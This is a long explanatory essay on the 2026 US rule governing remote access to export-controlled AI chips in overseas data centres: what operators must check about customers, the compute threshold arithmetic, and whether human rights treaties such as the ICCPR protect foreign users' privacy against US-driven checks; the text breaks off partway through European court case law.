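# What the United States and other states owe foreign users when AI chips are monitored abroad

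## Who is affected when the United States monitors AI chips in other countries?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep China from getting the most powerful AI chips. These chips do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Much of this processing power, or compute, is rented to customers, who send work over the internet to chips in a data centre and get results back.

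Chinese companies that could not buy AI chips because of US export controls could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, responded with the remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The security concern is serious. The text of the rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses of models trained on such compute. Data centres abroad now have to find out who their customers are in order to keep out prohibited ones.

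Those customers include many foreign users, meaning non-American people and organisations outside the United States that use compute running on chips under US export control. Most have never dealt with the US government. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators there should comply with it.

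### How a US rule reaches a chip abroad

American export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* extends the agency's authority to "all U.S. origin items wherever located". The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, in which an item's end user or end use changes. For example, an American firm might export a server to a distributor in Singapore, which reexports it to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which then transfers it by selling it to a data centre across town. That last sale may need a US licence even though both parties are Malaysian.

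Controls based on US origin alone would miss most of the advanced chips that American companies design, because factories in Taiwan make them. The regulations therefore include a foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under US control because of the technology used to make it. The rule covers an AI chip if it is on the list of advanced types and is either the direct product of listed US technology or software, or the output of a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. The industry relies so widely on American design software and machinery that few advanced chips fall outside the rule. The foreign direct product rule applies to chips bound for anywhere in the world, and the November rule did not change that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

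A chip can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on the chip, the destination, the user and the use, and some chips can spend their whole working lives abroad without anyone having to apply. The United States still has authority over these chips and can penalise violations. The US government tells foreign traders that "the law follows the goods", a phrase Avellar and Grunewald (2026) quote in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* to explain who is liable after a resale. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case needs an indictment from the Justice Department and usually an extradition.

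The agency's officials may investigate, demand information and check on chips after delivery in other countries, but the regulations direct them to act consistently with the host country's laws "to the extent possible". Companies must obey both the American rules and local law, so a data centre in Johor, for example, cannot defend a breach of one by showing that it complied with the other.

BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning was that the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results, so nobody has exported anything. The November rule narrows that exemption by attaching the control to the chip and what it is used for. If a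 data centre later puts its chips to a restricted use, the control applies to whoever holds them, including a company that had no part in the original sale.

### From the chipmaker to the user

Half a dozen firms can stand between Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and a person running a model. Some buyers deal with Nvidia directly. Others buy from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, which mount the chips in machines, or from resellers supplied by a handful of large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world. A data centre operator then installs the servers and keeps them powered and cooled. It may rent them out itself or lease a block of them to a cloud reseller, which rents out parts of the block by the hour. The user often has a contract only with the cloud reseller.

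Each firm in this chain knows little about the others beyond its direct suppliers and customers. US law partly allows for this. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. But a seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and it can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the answers. A cautious company naturally responds by questioning its customer and requiring that customer to question the next one.

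So a foreign user will usually be questioned by a business that fears BIS, and rarely by BIS itself. The reason is practical as well as legal. BIS is small for the task, even with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the most workable checks are those private firms carry out alongside the agency.

### Location, identity and work

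Compute monitoring covers the checks a government makes, or requires others to make, on where advanced chips are, who uses them and for what. Checks on location, users and uses reveal quite different things about people.

Location monitoring tracks the hardware. An inspector can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the export records, but inspectors can be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro covered up smuggling to China by setting out dummy servers with serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A cheap alternative that needs no visit is to time the chip's replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical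 fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia is developing a version of this method. A determined cheater can still defeat it by rerouting the traffic or taking over the measuring server.

The only names a location check is likely to collect are those of the data centre staff who show the inspectors round. The check does not show who was using the chip.

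Identity checks are different because they examine the person directly. Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar process for compute providers, who would establish a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose. For a company, much of this information comes from public filings, which screening software can search for links to firms on a US restricted list. An individual would probably have to show an identity document and explain what the compute is for. The main weakness, which Ansari also identifies, is that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others. Providers could share information to prevent this, which would make the checks more effective but also spread the customer's details further.

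The work run on chips can be monitored at very different levels of detail. Cloud providers already record the type of chip, hours used, power drawn and network traffic for billing. Software can use these records to guess what kind of job is running. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, without reading the customer's data. They achieved this under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Even with 95 per cent accuracy in practice, a provider with a thousand jobs would mislabel about fifty.

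Usage records show that an account trained something, when, and on what scale. Someone can link them to the account's owner only by combining them with identity records, and a provider that bills its customers holds both. Together, these records can expose a researcher's unpublished project or a company's product plans. Timing checks and workload classifiers are for now mostly proposals or optional tools, but identity checks, which reveal the most about a person, are already compulsory.

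### Three invented users

The three invented users below illustrate these effects. All are in countries for which the November rule introduced a licence requirement on advanced chips because of the risk of diversion.

A doctoral student in Malaysia rents eight chips from a cloud reseller for a month to train a speech recogniser for Iban, a language spoken in Borneo. She has no connection with China, but the reseller asks for her passport, the name of her university and a description of her project.

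A start-up in Singapore makes translation software. Its founders and most of its employees are Singaporean, but a parent company headquartered in Shenzhen owns most of its shares. The rule targets companies from Macau and from Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It treats a company as coming from one of these places if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company does business. The start-up is therefore in the target group because of its ownership, regardless of what its software does.

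A Brazilian firm forecasts harvests for farming cooperatives. It runs its models in a data centre near Campinas that also serves a Chinese customer the firm has never met. The data centre's operator now has to sort its customers by ownership. If the operator cannot get more chips or a licence it needs, the firm may have to run its forecasts elsewhere.

Only the start-up is a target, but all three have to answer questions because a front company would be unlikely to identify itself, and on an order form it might look exactly like a student with a speech project. An operator that questioned only customers who seemed Chinese would miss well-disguised front companies and insult many other people. For the student, the questions themselves are a small nuisance. How much more they harm her depends on who keeps her answers, for how long, and whether a foreign government gets them.

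### The human rights vocabulary

In law, privacy is a person's claim to keep part of their life and communication free from unjustified intrusion. The main global source of the right is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the United States ratified in 1992. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence" and entitles everyone to the law's protection against it (quoted in Milanovic 2015, *Human Rights Treaties and Foreign Surveillance*). The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets the guarantee in *General Comment 16* (1988) as covering interference by private parties as well as by states. This is relevant to the student, who hands her passport to a reseller rather than an official. A company's claim to privacy is weaker and more disputed than a person's.

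An interference with privacy is any act that intrudes on it, such as collecting, storing or sharing information about someone. An interference can be lawful, as a census usually is, so calling an identity check an interference leaves open whether it is justified.

The interference must meet three requirements. Legality means that a published law must authorise the interference and describe the circumstances in enough detail for people to foresee it. Necessity means that no milder measure would achieve the same aim. If counting the student's chip-hours were enough to rule her out as a threat, copying her passport would be hard to justify. Proportionality is the overall test, under which an interference must serve a legitimate aim, be needed for that aim, and do no more harm than good.

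Article 17 does not list these requirements. As *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), acknowledges, the article has no explicit limitations clause, and UN bodies have derived the tests from the words "arbitrary or unlawful". By contrast, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), to which the United States is not a party, explicitly requires an interference to be "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several named purposes, including national security.

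Export lawyers and human rights lawyers use "jurisdiction" to mean different things. BIS has regulatory jurisdiction over items, and claims it over a chip in Kuala Lumpur. In a human rights treaty, jurisdiction is the relationship that must exist between a state and a person before the state owes that person the treaty's rights. There is a long-running dispute over whether the United States has that relationship with the student using the chip.

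A remedy is a procedure for establishing that a wrong has occurred and putting it right, by correcting a record, restoring access or paying compensation. The American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, argues in *Informational Privacy in the Digital Age* that states bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must ensure effective remedies for victims of privacy breaches. If screening software confuses the student with a namesake at a Chinese military institute, she needs a way to learn of the mistake, contest it and get her eight chips back.

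## What must overseas data centres now find out about their customers?

Until November 2026, the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 on cloud computing allowed a data centre in Johor to rent advanced AI chips to a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy them. BIS reasoned the same way about software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could put a program on an American server and let foreigners use it from abroad without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

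Very large deals came to depend on this reading. Internal records of Megaspeed, a computing company with subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, show about US$13.3 billion of AI computing deals in 2024 and 2025, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, appears in them often, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. BIS now expects data centres to recognise customers like Apex that have a Singapore address and a Chinese parent.

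### When a data centre needs a licence

A new control in section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip with "knowledge" that a data centre will use it while supplying a significant volume of compute to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. BIS reviews applications case by case, so an operator may still serve such companies on a large scale if the agency agrees.

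The control covers the chips, the computers built around them, and related software and technology. Many US export controls stop applying to a foreign product when American parts make up only a small share of it. Morrison Foerster notes that this control has no such exemption, so the chips remain covered even when they are mounted in a foreign-made server.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The test applies at the time of each transaction. A distributor that asks a data centre sensible questions and gets plausible answers before selling it servers has probably not broken the rule, even if the operator lied. The distributor probably has broken it if it knew that the site's main tenant was a Shenzhen AI laboratory renting a thousand chips and asked nothing.

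A company counts as being from Macau or a D:5 country if the firm at the top of its chain of ownership is headquartered there. BIS first used this test for chip sales in November 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the rule now extends it to rented compute. The test covers Alibaba's Singapore unit as well as the hypothetical translation start-up. Nationality doesn't matter, so a Chinese citizen who founds an independent company in Kuala Lumpur and runs it from there is outside the target group.

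The compute counts whether the data centre supplies it directly or indirectly. An operator that leases a block of chips to a cloud reseller presumably has to learn something about the reseller's customers too, or those customers could easily avoid the rule by going through the reseller. BIS also counts data centres as one, even in different cities, if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole.

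Because the control still applies to the chips after delivery, BIS also requires a licence if an operator later starts supplying a significant volume of compute to companies in the target group. A change in a customer's ownership could have the same effect. If a Singaporean firm rented a thousand chips in March and a Chinese group bought the firm in September, the operator would then need a licence, even if the chips and the work stayed the same. An operator that checked customers only when they opened an account would miss this change.

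Data centres that were already supplying such companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions". This could mean that continuing the old service is itself a violation, or only that it puts the operator's next shipment of chips at risk. BIS also makes several assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster describe as significant but contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to contest those assertions.

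Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social media user sees, are the one use that does not need a licence, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large number of chips in Malaysia to rank its products. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing with them. It cannot learn this from the customer's name and ownership.

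### How many chips make a significant volume

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Including the bit length makes the comparison fair, since a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

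Nvidia's published specifications for the H100, a chip it launched in 2022, give about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure leaves out sparsity, a technique that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed, because the regulatory measure leaves it out as well. The calculation is then:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

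Servers for the H100 commonly hold eight chips, so the threshold is about 95 servers. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so its threshold is the same. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) places the H200 below 21,000 TPP, which is consistent with that speed. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them reach the threshold.

A cluster of 758 H100s is modest by the standards of leading AI companies, but much larger than most small customers rent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the H100's processing speed. The 758-chip cluster would need about five months to do that work. Because TPP measures capacity regardless of how long the chips are used, on a plain reading a customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend crosses the same threshold as one that rents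 them for a year.

The doctoral student in Malaysia rents eight chips. If they are H100s, their combined TPP is 126,656, or about one per cent of the threshold. But the rule counts only compute supplied to companies from Macau and D:5 countries. She is neither a company nor Chinese, so she could rent a thousand chips without triggering section 744.24.

The start-up's compute counts towards the threshold. If it rents 64 H100s, with a combined TPP of just over one million, it is far below the threshold on its own and the data centre operator needs no licence. It is less clear whether an operator with several Chinese-owned customers must add up their compute or assess each customer separately, because BIS refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity". The words "aggregate" and "significant volumes" suggest adding it up. On that reading, eleven start-ups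 of this size would keep the data centre below the threshold, and a twelfth would take it over. Each start-up's access would then depend partly on how much the others rent, which it has no way of knowing. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry consider commenting on both the threshold and how compute is added up.

The rule may affect the Brazilian crop forecaster more than the start-up, even though the forecaster has no Chinese owner. Suppose the Chinese customer at its data centre near Campinas rents 500 H100s there and 300 more at the operator's second site in Fortaleza. Neither amount reaches the threshold of 758, but if the sites are linked, the total is 800 chips, with a TPP of about 12.7 million. As BIS words the control, it then applies to advanced chips destined for use in that data centre, not only those the Chinese customer will use. The operator could therefore need a licence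 under section 744.24 for the new servers it meant to give the forecaster. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves customers in the target group from the rest. Doing so might let the forecaster get new chips without waiting.

A threshold for each data centre also leaves a gap. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without triggering the licence requirement. The gap matters less for training, because training one model across ten separate sites is slow and awkward, but running finished models there is easy. BIS can narrow the gap by setting a lower threshold, but the rule would then cover more ordinary companies.

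### What an operator asks, keeps and reports

BIS requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or D:5 countries. In its summary of the rule, BIS says little about how to do this, so much of what customers experience will depend on what operators infer they need to know. The table separates these inferences from the duties BIS states.

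| What the operator does | Basis |
|---|---|
| Finds out where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Required: the licence test depends on it |
| Looks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or D:5 countries | Required: BIS names it as part of due diligence |
| Asks whether the customer resells compute, and to whom | Inferred from the control on indirect access |
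| Adds up the TPP supplied to companies in the target group, across linked sites | Inferred: the operator cannot apply the threshold without it |
| Asks what the compute is for | Inferred, mainly for customers that rely on the recommender exemption |
| Copies an individual's passport | Inferred: BIS mentions no identity document in its summary |
| Repeats the questions during the contract | Inferred from the control on later changes of use |
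| Keeps the answers | Export records generally have a five-year retention period; applying it to customers who needed no licence is an inference |
| Applies for a licence before going over the threshold | Required, with 90 days for services that already existed |
| Sends BIS a regular list of all customers | No such duty appears in BIS's summary |

Operators must check for any Chinese ownership, even though the need for a licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If the Shenzhen company held a tenth of the start-up's shares and Singaporeans held the rest, the start-up would fall outside the target group, but the operator would still have to find out about the tenth. BIS requires this because ownership on paper can understate control. An operator that looked only for majority shareholders would miss a minority investor that runs the company through side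 agreements.

Law firms were already recommending such checks for chip sales. After BIS restated the headquarters test in May 2026, CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) advised exporters to check end users rigorously, including their ultimate beneficial owners, the people or companies at the top of the ownership chain. The November rule explicitly requires data centres to make similar checks.

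The check suits the student badly because the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, and she is not a company. Her passport shows her nationality, which the test ignores, but it does help the reseller confirm that she exists and compare her name with US lists of restricted parties, a separate obligation that predates the November rule. A cautious reseller will also want evidence that she is renting for herself and not as a front for somebody else. These are sensible aims, but for a customer with eight chips the reseller could achieve most of them by confirming her university address and method of payment. If it also keeps a copy of her passport for five years, it does so as a precaution of its own or on its lawyer's advice.

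Operators have a strong incentive to take such precautions, because asking too little may lose them their supply of chips, while asking too much may annoy a customer. BIS could reduce this imbalance by stating which checks are enough for small customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS put the rule into force without prior notice and comment, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

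### The licence for five countries

A second part of the November rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the users are, because of the risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS has also warned of consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

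Chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided whoever ships them reports to BIS. This gives American cloud companies an advantage. If an American company owns the data centre near Campinas, it can bring in new servers without the licence required for Brazil, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one and wait. Both still need a licence under section 744.24 if they supply more than the threshold to companies in the target group, because that control applies worldwide and the exemption covers only the five-country requirement.

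The crop forecaster might avoid delay by moving to the American provider, and the student might do the same if her reseller cannot get enough chips. BIS can defend the distinction because it has much more power over a company headquartered in the United States, which it can inspect, question and fine at home. Even so, the distinction may make it easier for users in five countries to get compute from an American company than from a local one.

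### Selling chips to Chinese companies

The start-up faces a stricter rule if it wants to buy chips instead of renting them. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company in the target group, wherever it does business. This requirement dates from 2023, but in January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, moved it to a different part of the regulations. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. Under the guidance, data centres acting in good faith could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

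In January 2026, a BIS rule made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200, if the exporter ships them from the United States to a user in China or Macau and meets a list of conditions. The presumption of denial stayed for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. BIS could therefore review the Shenzhen parent's application for H200s case by case, but would presume denial if its Singapore subsidiary applied for the same chips. If the subsidiary rents the chips instead, it needs no licence, and the data centre it rents from needs one only above the threshold.

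The January conditions go further than November's on customer checks. An exporter must describe to BIS the procedures that the data centre receiving the chips will use to keep out prohibited remote users. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls these "know your customer" screening. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter gets the names from the data centre or from anyone else in the transaction who knows them.

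If the start-up planned to rent H200s from a data centre in Shenzhen, the operator would give its name to an American exporter, which would pass it on to BIS. The student's name would not be reported, because Malaysia is not one of the eight countries. The data centre must also agree not to pass on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to any user the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS authorises it. These conditions apply only to exporters who want the more favourable review, but they are the clearest existing way for a remote customer's identity to reach the US government.

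### Checks that are still optional or proposed

In January 2024, BIS proposed a much broader system of customer identification. American cloud companies and the foreign resellers of their services would have to verify every foreign customer's identity, however little compute the customer rented, and record details such as name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP address. Americans would be exempt. Under the November rule, by contrast, data centres check whether their customers include particular companies. If the student's reseller got its compute from an American cloud company, the 2024 proposal would give the reseller a much stronger legal basis for the passport check, which the November rule leaves to its discretion.

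The second part of the proposal would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. That part drew on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification part still has a legal basis because it rests on an order Trump issued in January 2021. BIS received public comments on the proposal but has not finalised it, so no cloud company has to comply with it.

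Location checks on the chips are also voluntary for now. Nvidia's version is software that data centre operators can choose to install, initially for its Blackwell chips, which include the B200. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make checks compulsory. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting six months after enactment. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or been tampered with. Honest operators could then prove where their chips were without letting inspectors in. However, the bill would not help identify a Chinese company renting chips that are where they should be.

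The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express power over remote access itself. BIS currently acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items. This is why the November rule controls who can log in to a chip indirectly, by controlling the chip's movement and use. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. If it became law, BIS could require a licence for a particular customer's connection without tying it to a shipment or transfer, and the argument over what the 2009 and 2014 opinions still protect would largely disappear.

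Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Supporters of tighter controls hoped to pass them through the annual defence bill, which often includes measures that have stalled on their own. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for that bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

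## Do human rights treaties bind a state towards people outside its territory?

The doctoral student in Malaysia can rely on the ICCPR's right to privacy against the United States only if the United States owes her that right. Lawyers call this a threshold question because it comes before any judgement on the checks themselves. If the treaty does not cover her, the United States does not have to justify under it anything its chip rules do to her. If it does, the checks may still be lawful, but the United States has to show that they meet the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

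Most of the leading cases are about soldiers, prisons and kidnappings, and none concerns export controls. Lawyers therefore have to infer from them what a state owes to people abroad affected by its regulations.

### Two readings of one phrase

Under Article 2(1) of the ICCPR, each state undertakes to respect and ensure the treaty's rights "to all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as requiring a person to meet both conditions. On that reading, a student in Kuala Lumpur has no rights against the United States under the treaty, because she is not on US territory. On the rival reading, either condition is enough, so the treaty would protect her if she were subject to US jurisdiction. Her case would then depend on what "jurisdiction" means.

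The ICCPR's grammar supports the American reading, as even critics of the US position admit. The international lawyer Milanovic calls that reading probably the most natural one, and so does Van Schaack (2014) in *The United States' Position on the Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Obligations*, although she wants the government to abandon it. The 1990 convention on migrant workers also shows that states can write "or" when they mean it, since it protects people "within their territory or subject to their jurisdiction". But that treaty is much later than the ICCPR, so it is weak evidence of what the earlier drafters meant.

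People use "and" more loosely in everyday speech. Milanovic's example is a host who offers milk and sugar with coffee and would not be surprised if a guest took only milk. The US Supreme Court remarked in 1865 that courts must often read "and" as "or" to follow a legislature's intention. The strict reading is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the treaty. Article 12(4) protects people's right to enter their own country, which they mostly need when they are outside it.

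The drafting history partly supports both sides. Early drafts covered everyone within a state's "jurisdiction", and the United States proposed adding the words about territory. It was then an occupying power, and its delegate, Eleanor Roosevelt, did not want the treaty to oblige her government to legislate for the people of occupied countries while local authorities were taking back control. Some delegations opposed the change because they wanted states to keep duties towards their own citizens abroad. They were defeated, so the added words must have been a limit of some kind. But Roosevelt was worried about having to guarantee rights through new laws, and was not asking for American officials to be free to violate rights abroad. The International Court of Justice later reviewed the same records and concluded that the drafters only wanted to stop people living abroad from claiming rights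 from their home state that were the responsibility of the state where they lived.

The general law of treaties also requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose alongside the ordinary meaning of its words. Milanovic argues that the ICCPR was drafted largely in response to the Holocaust, so its drafters cannot have meant it to exclude Auschwitz, a German camp in occupied Poland. This is a good argument against the view that the ICCPR can never apply abroad, but it helps less in deciding how far the treaty extends, since someone could accept that it covers death camps and still doubt that it covers a passport check. A defender of the American reading could also reply that other treaties without a territorial limit, such as the Genocide Convention, already forbid such atrocities.

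### The American position since 1995

The best case for the US view rests on consent as well as grammar. A treaty creates duties for a state because the state agreed to them, and the United States asked for the territorial words and ratified a text that contained them. There is also a practical argument, which is that Malaysia has its own parliament, police and courts, and the United States cannot provide these for people living there. If every government had to guarantee the rights of everyone its policies affected, several governments might owe one person the same protection and disagree about how to provide it. Assigning responsibility by territory makes it clear which government is responsible.

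The US delegation first stated this position in March 1995, when a member of the Human Rights Committee asked. That is later than its defenders sometimes suggest. The Senate did not mention it when attaching conditions to ratification in 1992, and neither did the first US report to the Committee in 1994. The delegation gave three grounds: treaties presumptively apply only within a party's territory, Article 2(1) sets a dual requirement, and the negotiators clearly understood the territorial words that way when they added them. Milanovic thinks only the second has real merit. He argues that the presumption comes from domestic law on statutes and has no counterpart in treaty law, and that the drafting records show little clear understanding of any kind. He connects the timing with the American intervention in Haiti in 1994 and 1995, which had suddenly made the question practical.

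The George W. Bush administration repeated the position in 2005, without the presumption, as the Committee pressed it about prisoners in Guantánamo Bay, Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2008 it supplied some of the information the Committee wanted, but only "as a courtesy". In its report to the Committee, which the UN issued in 2012, the Obama administration described the position as one the United States had taken in the past and acknowledged that the Committee and the International Court of Justice disagreed, but did not say whether the government still held it.

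The hesitation reflected a disagreement inside the government. In October 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had written a memorandum concluding that the categorical position was wrong and that the United States should abandon it. He found that the text could be read in several ways and, after an extensive search of government records, could trace the position back only to 1995. He would have limited the duty to respect rights abroad to people under a state's authority and control. But other officials feared that his view would force changes in how the United States targeted and detained terrorism suspects, and they prevailed. A second Koh memorandum, from January 2013, adds little on the ICCPR because it concerns the Convention against Torture, which has different wording on territory.

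The New York Times published both documents in March 2014, a week before an American delegation appeared before the Committee. The delegation still reaffirmed the old position. That November the United States accepted that parts of the torture treaty applied at Guantánamo and on American ships and aircraft, but it made no similar concession on the ICCPR. The Committee was still objecting to the American position when it next reviewed the United States, in 2023.

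American diplomats have been careful to keep UN votes from weakening the US position. In 2013 the United States let the General Assembly adopt a resolution on digital privacy that expressed concern about cross-border surveillance, but stated that it read the text as consistent with its longstanding views on Article 2. Such statements matter legally because a state that consistently objects while a rule of customary law is forming through other states' practice can claim that the rule does not bind it. Van Schaack, despite her criticism, accepts that the United States qualifies as a consistent objector here.

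### What the Committee and the World Court have decided

The Human Rights Committee took the opposite view in 1981, long before the United States ratified the treaty, in Lopez Burgos v. Uruguay, a case about a man whom Uruguayan agents had abducted in Argentina. The Committee held that jurisdiction depended on the state's relationship to the person with respect to the violation, wherever it happened, and that it would be "unconscionable" to let a state do abroad what it could not do at home. One member, Christian Tomuschat, agreed on narrower grounds. He thought the treaty's territorial wording dealt with the practical difficulty of guaranteeing rights abroad and was never meant to permit deliberate attacks on a state's own citizens living there.

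In 2004, the Committee generalized its view in General Comment 31, which says that a state owes the treaty's rights to anyone within its "power or effective control", even outside its territory. That standard covers a prisoner much more clearly than a customer using monitored chips.

An older decision, Gueye v. France (1989), is closer to the student's situation. Retired soldiers in Senegal who had served in the French army complained that French law gave them smaller pensions than their French comrades. France affected them only through this law, with no troops around them and no control over the place where they lived. The Committee treated them as within French jurisdiction for the purpose of their pensions and found discrimination.

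In March 2014 the Committee recommended that American surveillance at home and abroad meet the same tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, whoever the targets were and wherever they lived. Amnesty International (2014) argued in a submission to the UN human rights office that a state's obligations, even abroad, depend on whether it controls what the right protects, which for privacy is a person's communications rather than their body. It compared reading a foreigner's messages to confiscating her property or trying her unfairly in her absence, all of which a government can do without detaining her. The Committee's 2018 comment on the right to life moved in this direction by covering people abroad whose lives a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably, but the Committee has not said the same about privacy.

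The Committee's interpretations carry authority but do not bind states. This is one reason the International Court of Justice matters, as Wilde (2015) explains in *Human rights beyond borders at the World Court*. The Court decides disputes between states and advises UN bodies. Until it addressed the question, governments could dismiss the wider reading as the opinion of a committee that was not a court. In 2004 it advised that the ICCPR applied to Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territories. It accepted that the wording of Article 2(1) allowed both readings and chose the wider one because of the treaty's purpose. In 2005 it applied the ICCPR to Ugandan forces in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in a judgment that bound both states.

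These decisions are strong authority against the claim that the ICCPR applies only within a state's own territory. They are less useful on regulation from a distance, because both concerned armies on foreign soil. Amnesty points out that the Court held Uganda responsible even in places Uganda did not occupy, but Ugandan soldiers were still present there.

### Control of an area and control of a person

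The European Court of Human Rights has the richest case law on this question. Its rulings do not bind the United States, but lawyers draw on them because the Court has decided so many kinds of case. Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to secure rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction" and does not mention territory. The Court has understood jurisdiction abroad as control of either an area or a person.

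The simpler test is whether a state controls an area. In Loizidou v. Turkey (1995), the Court held that a state whose army effectively controls part of another country must secure the Convention's rights there, whether or not it took the area lawfully. Turkey therefore had duties in northern Cyprus. The test does not protect people whom a state can harm without controlling the area they are in.

Banković v. Belgium (2001) concerned NATO's 1999 bombing of a television station in Belgrade. The applicants argued that the NATO states controlled the airspace and should owe duties in proportion to that control. The Court refused to hear the case. It said that jurisdiction was essentially territorial, that exceptions needed special justification, and that the Convention's rights could not be "divided and tailored" to suit a particular operation. Because the NATO states could not secure all of those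 rights in Belgrade, including the rights to education and free elections, they had no Convention duty towards the people they bombed there.

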